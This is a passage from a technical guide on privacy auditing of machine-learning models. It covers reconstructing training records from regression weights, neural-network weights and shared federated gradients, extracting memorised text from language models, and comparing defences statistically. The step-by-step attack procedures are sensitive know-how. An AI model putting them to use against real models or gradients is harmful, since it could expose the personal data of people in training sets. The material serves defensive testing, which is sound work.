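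Let *x* be a record's fields, with a 1 added at the front for the intercept, and let *y* be its outcome. A model with weights θ predicts *h*(*x*·θ). In linear and ridge regression *h* leaves its input unchanged, and in logistic regression it converts the input to a probability. Training minimises the total loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² that keeps the weights small, with λ = 0 in ordinary linear regression. At the minimum the gradient is zero:

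$$\sum_i e_i\,x_i + \lambda\theta = 0, \qquad \text{where } e_i = h(x_i\cdot\theta) - y_i.$$

The attack takes the weights, λ and all the known records as inputs, and returns the missing record:

1. Calculate the model's error *eᵢ* on each known record.
2. Add up *eᵢxᵢ* over the known records, then add λθ. Call the result *s*.
3. The gradient is zero, so the missing record must satisfy *e x* = −*s*.
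4. The first entry of *x* is 1, so *e* = −*s*₁. Dividing gives *x* = *s*/*s*₁.
5. The outcome is the model's prediction minus its error, *y* = *h*(*x*·θ) + *s*₁.

The formula for *y* in Balle and colleagues' theorem differs from step 5 and seems to be a misprint. If the software doesn't penalise the intercept, the λ term disappears from *s*₁.

Suppose a firm with three employees publishes a least-squares linear regression of their pay on years of service: pay = 20.5 + 1.75 × years, in thousands of pounds. The attacker knows that one employee has 0 years of service and earns 21, and another has 2 years and earns 23. The model predicts 20.5 and 24 for them, so the errors (actual pay minus predicted pay) are 0.5 and −1. Least-squares errors sum to zero, so the third employee's error is 0.5. The errors multiplied by years also sum to zero, so the third employee has 2/0.5 = 4 years of service.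 The model predicts 27.5 for that person, and adding the error of 0.5 gives their actual pay, 28.

The attack works just as well on a model that generalises well as on one that overfits, so good accuracy on new data doesn't protect against it. It fails if the target lies exactly on the fitted line of an unpenalised linear regression, because both sums are then zero. This can't happen in logistic regression, because the predicted probability never reaches 0 or 1.

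Rounding can also stop the calculation. With 10,000 known records, an error of 0.00005 in the intercept changes *s*₁ by 0.5, which is as large as the whole signal in the example. But rounding doesn't guarantee protection, because an attacker could still use the rounded weights to rule out many values.

### Training a network to reverse the training

A neural network has many possible solutions, and training may stop before it reaches any of them, so the balance equation no longer gives the target record. Balle and colleagues instead treat training as a function that maps the target record to the model's weights, with the other records fixed. A second network can learn from examples to recover the record from the weights.

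The attack takes as input the released weights, the known records, the training procedure with its starting weights, and substitute records. It reconstructs one record.

1. For each substitute, train a shadow model on the known records plus that substitute, using the same starting weights as the released model.
2. Write each shadow model's weights as one long list. Rescale each position in the list to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, because some weights are otherwise too small to have any effect.
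3. Train the second network, called a reconstructor, to take such a list and return the substitute that produced it.
4. Give the reconstructor the released model's weights. Its output is the guess.

In step 3, Balle and colleagues penalised pixel-by-pixel differences between the output and the substitute. For colour photographs, they also used a measure of perceived similarity and a third network that penalised unrealistic images.

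Training the shadow models takes most of the computation, but a tester can reuse them. One reconstructor can attack many targets if the known records stay the same, and Balle and colleagues used one for 1,000 targets. When they changed the known records, they could adapt an existing reconstructor with far fewer new shadow models than they needed to train one from scratch.

Withholding part of the model may not prevent reconstruction. On one digit classifier with about 79,000 weights, the attack still beat the nearest-neighbour rule when it used only the 1,010 weights of the final layer. An ordinary membership test can also fail to detect leakage. One such test ranked a random member above a random non-member 51 per cent of the time on a group of CIFAR-10 models, barely better than chance, although the reconstructor recovered the photographs well. The comparison is uneven, however, because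 the reconstructor's attacker also knew all the other records.

To find out why the attack fails without the starting weights, Balle and colleagues trained 1,000 digit models with a target record and 1,000 without it. The models' losses on the target separated the two groups perfectly when the starting weights were identical, but overlapped almost completely when they were random. This suggests that random starting weights hide most of one record's effect, although another statistic might still separate the groups.

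A tester also can't judge a reconstruction by whether it looks real, because against models trained with strong differential privacy, the reconstructor produced realistic digits that were completely wrong. The attack has worked only on small models, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers among them were right only about 40 per cent of the time. Balle and colleagues leave larger models to future work.

### Recovery from weights alone

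In 2022, Haim and colleagues devised an attack that needs neither the other records nor shadow models. It relies on a theorem about networks that sort inputs into two classes using ReLU neurons, which output zero unless their input is positive. If training continues long enough under certain conditions, the weights approach, up to scale, a weighted sum over the training records:

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0.$$

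Here Φ is the network's output, *yᵢ* is 1 or −1 depending on the class, and λᵢ measures how much record *i* contributes. Only the records closest to the boundary between the classes contribute, so the attack can't recover any others.

The attacker starts with the weights and the network's design, and ends with a set of candidate records:

1. Create random candidate records, and give each one a class and a multiplier λ.
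2. Calculate the weighted sum for the candidates and measure its distance from the real weights. Add a penalty for negative multipliers and, optionally, for candidates that don't look like the expected kind of data.
3. Adjust the candidates and multipliers to reduce the total, and repeat until it stops falling.

A low total shows that the candidates fit the weights, but other records may fit equally well. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (Wynne, 2025) gives a simple example. A linear regression on the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) gives the line *y* = *x*, and so does a regression on (1, 1) and (2, 2). Nobody can tell from the line which pair was the training data. Wynne argues that researchers too often blame the attack for such failures when the cause is that the model retains only some features of its data.

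Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, prove that the same problem affects the networks Haim and colleagues attacked. Without prior knowledge of the data, infinitely many sets of records fit the weights perfectly. An attacker can make a new set by splitting a record in two. For example, a training record with a single field, age 40, and a multiplier of 2 can become two records aged 30 and 50, each with a multiplier of 1. The multipliers still add up to 2, and the ages times their multipliers still add up to 80. If the new records activate the same neurons as the original and fall in the same class, the weighted sum doesn't change. An attacker can also merge two similar records into one with values between theirs.

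For two-layer networks, the false records can be arbitrarily far from the true ones if the training data leave some direction unused. For example, if a corner pixel is black in every training image, a candidate with an extremely bright corner can fit just as well. An attacker who knows the normal range of pixel values would reject it, which is why prior knowledge matters so much. In Refael and colleagues' experiments on artificial data and CIFAR photographs, reconstructions were further from the training data when the attacker knew that range less precisely. They also found that networks trained for longer were harder to attack, even though they satisfy the theorem more closely.

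For most census blocks, only one reconstruction fit the published tables, but for these networks more than one provably fits, so an attacker can't tell a recovered record from a false one by its fit. The networks may still be unsafe, because real attackers usually know something about the data, and Haim and colleagues' attack used such knowledge to recover real training images. A tester should give the attack only the prior knowledge a real attacker would have, since starting it near the true records would exaggerate the leakage.

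### Inverting shared gradients

In federated learning, participants send a central server gradients instead of their data. A gradient from a few records is much closer to the data than a finished model is. The usual attack looks for data that would produce the same gradient:

$$\min_{x,\,y}\; d\big(\nabla_\theta L(x,y),\; \nabla_\theta L(x^*,y^*)\big).$$

Here *L* is the training loss, (*x*\*, *y*\*) is the participant's real record and its label, (*x*, *y*) is the attacker's guess, and *d* measures the distance between gradients, often by the angle between them. The inputs are the current model and the participant's gradient, and the output is a reconstructed record:

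1. Start with random noise, or with a guess based on prior knowledge.
2. Calculate the gradient this guess would produce.
3. Change the guess slightly to bring its gradient closer to the real one.
4. Repeat, typically about 10,000 times. For images, a penalty on abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels helps to keep the result natural.

The risk has already affected real projects. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens et al., 2025) describes a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish privacy regulator concluded that the shared weights might expose patient data to gradient inversion, and the project was not extended.

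Valadi and colleagues then tested how realistic the threat is for images. They assumed an "honest-but-curious" server, which follows the rules but tries to learn what it can from the gradients it receives. They made the attacker's task easy by using one image at a time and revealing its label. Even so, the attack recovered nothing recognisable from three normally trained object detectors. Only one of five modern image classifiers at full resolution gave a partial reconstruction with recognisable structure.

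A failed search might mean that the gradient lacks the information or that the search didn't find it. Valadi and colleagues distinguish these with a test that needs less computation and uses the true image, which a tester has but an attacker doesn't. They move in small steps from random noise to the true image. At each step, they check whether moving towards the true image reduces the gradient distance more than the best of ten random moves of the same length. For the three detectors, the best random move reduced it more at 88 to 97 per cent of the steps, so the gradient distance gave the search almost no guidance towards the true image.

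This test takes about 4,000 gradient calculations. One attack takes about 10,000 steps, each requiring more computation, or 100,000 steps when the tester also tunes its settings. In the experiments, no model that failed the test was open to reconstruction. Passing was weak evidence that a model was vulnerable, because the attack failed on some models even though the true direction nearly always came out ahead.

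One of the detectors also shows how easily a tester can get a false negative. When clients calculated gradients with the model's normalisation statistics fixed, which is not how they would normally train it, the attack recovered faint but visible structure. But the distance between gradients varied by only about one part in ten billion, so with ordinary single-precision arithmetic the attack returned a uniform image. A tester who saw only that image might have reported that the model was safe.

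### Where gradients still give records away

Valadi and colleagues limit their conclusion to images, and to attackers without a generative model of the participants' data. It may not hold for tables of records, such as the Swedish patient data. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a malicious server can recover exact records from such tables, even when each gradient combines a large batch of records.

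Their attack begins with a property of a network's first layer, if it is fully connected and uses ReLU neurons. For one record *x*, the gradient for a neuron's weights is some number *c* times *x*, and the gradient for its bias (the neuron's intercept) is *c*. Dividing the first by the second gives *x* exactly, much as dividing by *s*₁ did for regression. With many records, the division gives only a weighted average of those that activate the neuron. The server's problem is to isolate one record at a time:

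1. Send participants a model in which many first-layer neurons use the same weights but different biases. Each neuron then responds to the records above a different threshold.
2. Compare the gradients of neurons with neighbouring thresholds to find out what the records between the thresholds contribute.
3. Use an algebraic test to check whether exactly one record lies between them. If so, calculate that record and its outcome.
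4. Otherwise, send a new model with thresholds closer together, and repeat.

The server needs only the possible range of each field, not a sample of similar data. The algebraic test matters because nobody can tell by looking whether a row of numbers describes a real patient. An attack that correctly recovers 10 per cent of the records is much more dangerous if the attacker knows which reconstructed records are correct.

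The attack assumes that participants use whatever model they receive and return one gradient calculated from all their data. Valadi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that participants can detect this kind of tampering. A developer can therefore treat the malicious server as a separate risk, but only if participants check the models.

Exact recovery doesn't always require tampering. According to Diana and colleagues, attacks by an honest-but-curious server have worked on batches of up to 200 records, provided the batch has fewer records than each record has input values. That condition usually holds for images and text but rarely for tables. *SPEAR++* (2025) describes a faster way to separate the records in a batch and notes that researchers still poorly understand when gradient inversion is a realistic threat.

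Defences are also hard to judge from failed attacks. In *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) object that most studies test a defence against only one attack, so it is unclear whether the defence is good or the attack is weak. They recommend comparing defences by how well the strongest attack on each one performs. They also derive theoretical limits for two-layer networks. In their analysis, secure aggregation, which shows the server only the participants' combined gradient, amounts to using a larger batch. The server can't tell which participant a recovered record came from, but the record may still identify someone if it contains a name.

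### Extraction from language models

A language model can reproduce its training text directly, so the tester only has to check whether it does. The standard test takes a passage from the training data and returns a yes or no:

1. Split the passage into a beginning and an ending, often of 50 tokens each.
2. Give the model the beginning.
3. Let the model continue, choosing the most likely token at every step. This is called greedy decoding.
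4. Count the passage as extracted if the continuation matches the real ending.

Most people use language models with some randomness, and they can try more than once. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore ask how likely the ending is to appear within *n* attempts. The probability *p* of producing it in one attempt is the product of the probabilities the model gives to each correct token in turn. The probability of producing it at least once is then

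$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If *p* is 0.001, the ending has a 63 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 attempts, and reaching 90 per cent takes 2,302 attempts. A test that samples a single continuation would miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. One pass through the model gives all the token probabilities, so the tester doesn't have to generate thousands of continuations. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by generating 1,000 continuations for each of 250 passages, and the results matched.

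Greedy decoding can miss a passage that the model has memorised well. In one of Hayes and colleagues' examples, a model had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the right 50-token ending, so a user would need about six attempts on average. But one of the correct tokens was only the second most likely at its position, so greedy decoding chose a different token there.

Greedy decoding can also overstate the chance that a user will see a memorized ending. Suppose each of the 50 correct tokens has a probability of 0.87. Greedy decoding always reproduces the ending, but a user who samples has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of seeing it. The greedy result therefore doesn't show what either an ordinary user or a persistent attacker would see.

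Hayes and colleagues compared greedy decoding with a probabilistic test that allows many attempts, using 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which were in the training data of the language model Pythia 2.8B. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of the passages, while the maximum over many attempts was 9.04 per cent. Pythia 1B leaked more than GPT-Neo 1.3B under greedy decoding but less under the probabilistic test, so a developer who compares models with greedy decoding could choose the one that leaks more.

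### Telling memorised text from predictable text

With enough attempts, a model may produce text it has never seen. Hayes and colleagues repeated their test on 10,000 emails from outside the training data. The model had at least a 90 per cent chance of producing the correct ending within 500,000 attempts for 0.3 per cent of these unseen emails, compared with 4.4 per cent of the training emails. Most of the matches with the training emails therefore reflect memorisation.

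Short endings are much less reliable evidence of memorization. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested the language model OLMo 2 32B on Wikipedia passages. With 10-token endings, the model reproduced unseen text about 24 per cent as often as training text, so roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were false positives.

Unusual test methods can fail in the same way. Some researchers search for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and count finding one as evidence that the model memorised the sentence. Cooper and colleagues used this method to make Llama 2 13B produce a famous sports quotation. It also worked with a basketball player's remark from 2026, which the model could not have memorised because its training had ended long before.

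They propose setting the threshold from text the model can't have memorised:

1. Collect unseen passages that resemble the training passages in source, format and length.
2. Calculate the model's probability of producing each ending.
3. Choose an acceptable false-positive rate and set the threshold accordingly. With 999 unseen passages and a rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is the tenth-highest probability.
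4. Count a training passage as memorised only if its probability is above the threshold.

The comparison serves the same purpose as the people outside the data in the tests on synthetic records. Its reliability depends on how closely the two groups match, and the model may still have memorised a passage below the threshold in a way that another prompt would reveal.

For 50-token endings from books, the thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B ranged from 10<sup>−27</sup> to 10<sup>−21</sup>. A passage can therefore be far too probable to be a coincidence and still need about 10<sup>21</sup> attempts to appear. Cooper and colleagues call memorised text "extractable" only if an attacker is almost certain to obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. A developer can use these thresholds to detect memorisation, and the number of attempts needed to judge whether anyone could extract the text.

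### What developers publish

Google regularly publishes extraction tests with its models, including those with downloadable weights (*Gemma 2*, 2024; *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025) and closed ones (*Gemini 2.5*, 2025). *VaultGemma* (2025) gives the results for a Gemma model trained with differential privacy. Meta has published similar tests for its Llama models.

| Report | Result |
|---|---|
| *Gemma 2* | Less than 0.1% of outputs matched the training text exactly |
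| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | Lower rates than all earlier Gemma and Gemini models; matches including near-copies about 24 times as common as exact ones; no personal information seen in the memorised text |
| *Gemini 2.5* | Much lower rates than earlier models; no personal information seen in the memorised text |
| *VaultGemma* | No memorisation detected in about a million training samples |

VaultGemma's result is notable because the model uses the older design and training recipe of Gemma 2, which did memorise some text. If none of a million random samples was extractable, the true rate is probably below three in a million. At that rate, a model trained on ten billion such passages could still reproduce up to 30,000 of them. The test also covers only one way of prompting the model.

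Hayes and colleagues criticise release reports for relying on a single greedy attempt. The share of leaks this misses seems to vary. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) reports a test of an open model called Comma, with ten outputs for each prompt. Long matches with the training data appeared in 2.15 per cent of the outputs, and 3.1 per cent of the prompts produced at least one. Those prompts produced a match in about seven of their ten outputs on average, so one attempt would have found about two-thirds of the leaks that ten found. This gap is much smaller than the sevenfold one for Pythia, but a determined attacker could make far more than ten attempts.

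For a developer with confidential records, the rate for the sensitive parts may matter more than the average over all training text. A model that reproduces one passage in 10,000 may be acceptable if the passages are software licences, but not if they are patients' letters. A developer who has the weights can calculate *p* separately for each phone number or diagnosis in the data.

| Attack | Access needed | Cost | What failure would mean |
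|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recovery from a regression | Precise final weights, the training objective and every other record | One pass through the known records | Rounding, noise or incomplete training spoiled the calculation, or the target lay exactly on the line; some information may remain |
| Reconstructor network | Weights or outputs, starting weights, every other record and a supply of substitutes | Thousands of shadow models and a large second network | The tester may have trained too few shadow models; if the starting weights were secret, they may have protected the record |
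| Recovery from weights alone | Final weights, the network's design and some knowledge of the data | One long search, with no shadow models | Other datasets may fit equally well, but an attacker with better prior knowledge might succeed |
| Gradient inversion, honest-but-curious server | The model and a participant's gradient | About 10,000 steps per attempt, or 100,000 with tuning | The gradient may lack the information, or the search may have got lost; says nothing about a malicious server |
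| Gradient inversion, malicious server | Control over the model sent to participants | Several rounds of training | The thresholds didn't separate the records, or participants detected the tampering |
| Extraction from a language model | Training passages and the model's outputs, plus token probabilities for the probabilistic test | One query per passage | The text may still appear after more attempts or with a different prompt |

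## Comparing architectures, regularisation and noise levels

A developer with working attacks can run them on several versions of a model and look for one that leaks less. But a lower attack score doesn't always mean a safer model. The attack may be less suited to that version, or the difference may be due to chance.

### Designing the comparison

A comparison can go as follows:

1. Train a default version, then others that each differ from it in one respect, such as width or learning rate. Keep the data and random seeds the same where possible.
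2. Tune the attack afresh for every version, with the same computing budget each time.
3. Measure each version's usefulness, for example its accuracy on new data, alongside its leakage.
4. Vary together the factors that are likely to affect each other.
5. Plot every version as a point, with usefulness on one axis and leakage on the other. Discard any version that another one beats on both.

Researchers often skip step 2 and use the same attack settings throughout so that only the model changes, but a model that happens to resist those settings will then look safe. Liu and colleagues judge each defence by the strongest attack on it, and compare only defences that reduce usefulness by the same amount.

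*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) illustrates step 4. Its eight language models cover every combination of two model sizes, two amounts of training text, and the presence or absence of inserted sensitive passages. This design can show, for example, whether extra training text helps a large model as much as a small one. Testing every combination of ten factors with two settings each would require 1,024 models, so a developer can usually cross only the few factors that mattered most in step 1.

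### Balle and colleagues' factor study

Balle and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind with their reconstructor network, which learns to recover a missing image from a model's weights. They attacked 1,000 models in each setting, one for each target image. The figures below are average mean squared errors, so a lower figure means more leakage.

| Change from the default | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
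|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Number of known records: 1,000 instead of 10,000 (MNIST), 50,000 instead of 5,000 (CIFAR-10) | 0.0094 | 0.0039 |
| Larger model: 10 times the parameters (MNIST), twice (CIFAR-10) | 0.0079 | 0.0047 |
| Longer training: 250 epochs (MNIST) or 200 (CIFAR-10) instead of 100 | 0.0121 | 0.0094 |
| ReLU activations instead of ELU | 0.0182 | 0.0324 (fails) |
| Learning rate cut to a twentieth (MNIST) or a tenth (CIFAR-10) | 0.0049 | 0.0055 |
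| Attacker uses only some of the layers | 0.0124 | 0.0257 |
| Attacker sees only the model's outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attacker doesn't know the starting weights | 0.0695 (fails) | 0.0931 (fails) |
| *Threshold for success* | *0.0232* | *0.0291* |

An epoch is one pass through the training data, and an activation is the function each neuron applies to its input. The last three changes concern what the attacker has, while the developer makes the others. Of the developer's changes, only using ReLU stopped the attack, and only on CIFAR-10.

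Balle and colleagues also trained models with differential privacy. On both datasets, even a large ε stopped the attack and barely reduced the models' accuracy. They acknowledge that the attack could have failed because of its own limitations.

### Factors that affect each other

When Balle and colleagues trained on all the data at every step, the learning rate made little difference to whether the attack worked. Most developers train on random batches instead. An attacker who knew the random seed for the batches still succeeded, even when the batches were small. When the attacker didn't know the seed, a higher learning rate made reconstruction harder. Varying the learning rate only in the default setting, which used all the data at every step, would not have revealed this effect.

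The effect of longer training also depended on other choices. These are the errors on CIFAR-10 for two optimisers, the methods that update the weights:

| Known records | Optimiser | 100 epochs | 250 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0041 | 0.0126 | 0.0170 |
| 1,000 | Adam | 0.0052 | 0.0065 | 0.0068 |
| 5,000 | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0049 | 0.0201 | 0.0761 (fails) |
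| 5,000 | Adam | 0.0052 | 0.0062 | 0.0143 |
| 10,000 | Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0209 | 0.0385 (fails) | 0.0761 (fails) |
| 10,000 | Adam | 0.0081 | 0.0208 | 0.0357 (fails) |

Early stopping made reconstruction easier here, although developers often use it to prevent overfitting and might expect it to protect the data too. It mostly made membership inference harder. With 5,000 known records and Adam, a membership test ranked a random member above a random non-member 63 per cent of the time after 100 epochs and 87 per cent after 500. A developer who tested only one of these attacks would therefore reach a conclusion about whether early stopping reduces leakage that depended on which attack they chose.

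Balle and colleagues could not explain why reconstruction worsened sharply after about 240 epochs in the default CIFAR-10 setting. They suspected small random variations in the hardware's arithmetic, but removing these made no difference.

### Two readings of the ReLU result

When a record gives a ReLU neuron a negative input, the neuron outputs zero and the record doesn't change the weights leading into it. Balle and colleagues found that the target record had no direct effect on more than 60 per cent of the model's weights. They suspect that this is why the weights of a ReLU network contain less information about the target.

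One of their experiments supports this. They moved the neuron's cutoff from 0 to −0.5, so that small negative inputs still had an effect. The error on MNIST fell from 0.0182 to 0.0096, close to the range of the ten other activations tested (0.0077 to 0.0092).

The other possibility is that the attack doesn't suit ReLU networks. With deterministic training, an informed adversary can still tell two candidate images apart by retraining with each, if the resulting models differ at all. The weights can therefore hold information that the reconstructor misses. Other attacks, including one by Haim and colleagues that uses only the weights, have recovered images from ReLU networks, although from much smaller training sets. The experiments don't show how much each explanation contributes, so a developer shouldn't rely on ReLU for protection without trying an attack designed for it.

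### Model size

Balle and colleagues found almost no effect of model size, but other researchers have found a large one. In *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2025) argue that recovering *n* records with *d* values each generally requires at least *dn* parameters, because there are *dn* numbers to find. They support this rule with theorems about networks that train only their last layer, and with experiments on other kinds of network.

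One experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 images of 3,072 values each, so *dn* was 307,200. A model needs only about 100 parameters to fit the labels of 100 images, but reconstruction became possible only when the number of parameters was of the order of *dn*. At ten times *dn*, the attack recovered the whole training set.

The same count may explain why size made no difference to the informed adversary, who has only one record to find. An MNIST image has 784 values, and even the smallest network that Balle and colleagues attacked had 805 parameters.

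In *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026) prove that redundancy in the data lowers the model width that guarantees reconstruction. If 20 of a table's 30 numerical fields are fixed linear combinations of the other ten, that width depends on ten dimensions rather than 30. A developer who counts columns could therefore overestimate how large a model must be before it exposes its data.

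The number of records matters as well. Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction*, extended the attack that uses only the weights. With ten training images, they could reconstruct all of them from networks more than 50 neurons wide. With 500 images, they recovered at most 8 per cent, even from networks 1,000 neurons wide. They recovered more of the 500 when the network sorted images into ten categories (101 images) than when it used two (40 images).

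*FictionalQA* (2025) reviews research that found larger language models memorise more text, and after fewer repetitions. But a later comparison of four small models shows that size alone is a poor guide to how much models from different families memorise.

### Weight decay, dropout and label smoothing

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages overfitting. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights with the same term that ridge regression uses, (λ/2)‖θ‖². *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that more weight decay narrowed the gap between a language model's performance on its training data and on new data, a standard sign of less overfitting.

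Yet Buzaglo and colleagues found that some amounts of weight decay made reconstruction easier. As in regression, the gradient of the loss and the penalty together is zero at a minimum, so

$$\theta = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \ell'_i\,\nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i),$$

where Φ is the network's output and ℓ′ᵢ measures how the loss on record *i* changes with that output. The weights are then a weighted sum over the training records, which is what the attack needs. Without weight decay, the weights may approach such a sum only after extremely long training. Weight decay also allowed Buzaglo and colleagues to recover images from a convolutional network, which the original attack had failed to do. Their networks were small, and nobody seems to have shown the same effect in a language model, but the result shows that less overfitting doesn't guarantee less leakage.

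Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training. Liu and colleagues analyse its effect on attacks that use gradients from two-layer networks, and find that it works like making the network narrower. Switching off half the neurons multiplies their limits on the reconstruction error by √2, or about 1.4, so a developer should expect only modest protection from dropout.

Label smoothing replaces a definite label with a slightly uncertain one. With three categories and a smoothing factor of 0.3, the label (1, 0, 0) becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting, 2023) tested its effect on face-recognition models in which each category is one person. The paper's attack generates a face that the model confidently assigns to a chosen person. It recovers the person's general appearance rather than a particular photograph, and succeeds if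 a separate classifier recognises the person.

| Training | Model accuracy, FaceScrub | Attack success, FaceScrub | Model accuracy, CelebA | Attack success, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary labels | 94.9% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 81.8% |
| Smoothing factor 0.1 | 97.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 92.9% |
| Smoothing factor −0.05 | 91.5% | 14.3% | 83.6% | 26.4% |

Ordinary label smoothing made the models more accurate and the attack more successful, especially when each person had few photographs. A negative smoothing factor, which penalises any confidence in the wrong categories, made the attack less successful but lowered accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points.

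The apparent protection from negative smoothing needs more testing. Struppek and colleagues ran one attack on each model, with the same settings every time. Negative smoothing made the attack's search keep changing direction. This suggests that the attack failed because its search was unstable, and doesn't prove that the information was missing. The researchers ask whether an adjusted attack would do better.

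### Repetition and duplicates

Removing duplicates from the training data reduces leakage, often without making the model less useful. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) cites an experiment in which models trained on the original text produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained on text with duplicates and near-duplicates removed. Deleting only identical documents would leave the near-duplicates, which contribute to memorisation about 0.8 times as much as exact copies, according to research cited in *Merlin* (2026).

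Repetition can also waste computing power. In the experiments for *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), repeated documents made up a tenth of the training text. In the worst case, the largest model performed only as well as a model trained without repetition would have with about two-thirds of the computation.

To measure the effect of repetition, a tester should assign passages to repetition levels at random, because the passages people repeat most may also be the easiest to memorise. Wei and colleagues did this, inserting passages between 0 and 256 times. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) used 12 groups of 2,810 book excerpts, repeated between 1 and 128 times. As a further precaution, it balanced the groups by how predictable the text already was to a language model.

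Wei and colleagues found that leakage depends on how often a passage appears relative to the size of the whole training set. A password that appears once is safer among 500 billion tokens than among 100 billion. Passages that appeared only early in training were less likely to remain in the finished model. Wei and colleagues recommend adding more training text and putting sensitive text first, but a developer should test the second recommendation with their own learning-rate schedule. In the experiments at OpenAI with four-digit codes, early canaries leaked less at a constant learning rate but more when the rate gradually fell.

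### Clipping and noise, with accuracy alongside

DP-SGD clips each record's gradient and adds noise, so a comparison should also test clipping alone. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) did this with four models of one to two billion parameters in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the training data, each between 1 and 50 times, then prompted the trained models with the preceding text and checked whether they produced the right address or number. The table shows the share extracted across all levels of repetition, and accuracy on MNLI, a language-understanding test with three possible answers.

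| Model | No protection: extracted / accuracy | Clipping only: extracted / accuracy | DP-SGD, ε = 5: extracted / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.6% / 78.8% | 15.2% / 80.7% | 0% / 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 45.7% / 86.5% | 28.8% / 86.3% | 0% / 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.3% / 74.6% | 9.1% / 78.3% | 0% / 58.0% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 5.4% / 54.1% | 4.5% / 63.9% | 0% / 32.4% |

For Llama, clipping alone gave higher accuracy and lower leakage than no protection, so a developer could discard the unprotected version. For Gemma 3, clipping increased both accuracy and leakage. Clipping kept Llama's leakage near zero for secrets that appeared up to ten times, but the attack extracted every secret that appeared 50 times.

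DP-SGD stopped every extraction, but the loss of accuracy varied widely. VaultGemma did no better than random guessing on MNLI, so extractions against it may have failed partly because it had learned little. The comparison may also exaggerate the accuracy lost to DP-SGD, because Noor and colleagues used the same learning rate and number of epochs for all three kinds of training, and noisy training often needs different settings.

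The formal guarantee doesn't explain why the attack extracted none of the most repeated secrets. It covers one training example at a time, and for 50 copies the limit weakens to ε = 250, which rules out almost nothing. Noor and colleagues also found no extraction at ε = 3 or ε = 8. An attack that scores zero at every noise level can't help a developer choose between them, so the developer needs a stronger attack.

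The choice of attack could also have changed the ranking of the models. Of the unprotected models, VaultGemma showed more leakage than Llama in a membership test, but the extraction attack recovered six times as many secrets from Llama.

### How much of a difference is chance

If an attack fails in all of 1,000 independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. A rate of 0.3 per cent would produce 1,000 failures in a row about one time in 20. In general, the upper limit after *N* trials with no successes is about 3/*N*, so ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, all of them failures.

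Suppose attacks succeed in none of 1,000 trials against design A and five of 1,000 against design B. B's result is consistent with a true success rate between roughly 0.16 and 1.16 per cent. If both designs leaked equally, all five successes would still fall on the same design about one time in 16. The result therefore favours A, but not by enough to rule out chance at the usual 5 per cent level.

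These formulas assume independent trials. Noor and colleagues observed no extractions in 9,600 attempts with DP-SGD, which would give an upper limit of 0.03 per cent if the attempts were independent. But they reused the same 800 secrets across four models and three training runs, and most secrets appeared ten times or fewer. Only 80 appeared 50 times. Counting each of those 80 once, for one model, gives an upper limit of about 3.7 per cent.

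Using the same targets for both designs makes a comparison more precise. Suppose an attack recovers 60 of 1,000 records from design A and 45 of 1,000 from design B. If each design had different targets, the difference of 1.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of about 2.0 points, so it could easily be chance. Now suppose both designs had the same targets, and the attack recovered 40 of them from both designs, 20 only from A and 5 only from B. The margin of error shrinks to about 1.0 point, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

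Testing more targets doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from training. Two training runs of the same design can leak different amounts, and testing 1,000 targets in one model measures only one run. Noor and colleagues trained each version three times, which gives only a rough estimate. If the three results have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the margin of error on their average is about 5 points. Balle and colleagues repeated their default experiment ten times with different data, starting weights and targets, and found little variation.

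### Selection bias and separate targets

Tuning the attack for every version introduces its own bias. Suppose a tester tries 20 attacks on the same 200 records, and each attack has a true success rate of 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will, by chance, score about 14 per cent on average.

The bias grows with the number of attempts. The best of five such attacks would score about 12.5 per cent, and the best of 50 about 15 per cent. A design attacked in 50 ways would therefore seem to leak more than an equally safe one attacked in five.

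The tester can avoid this by randomly dividing the targets into two groups. They use one group to tune the attacks and choose the best, then run only that attack on the other group and report the result. In the example, the expected score on the second group is 10 per cent. Balle and colleagues kept their 1,000 test images separate from the images they used to train the reconstructor.

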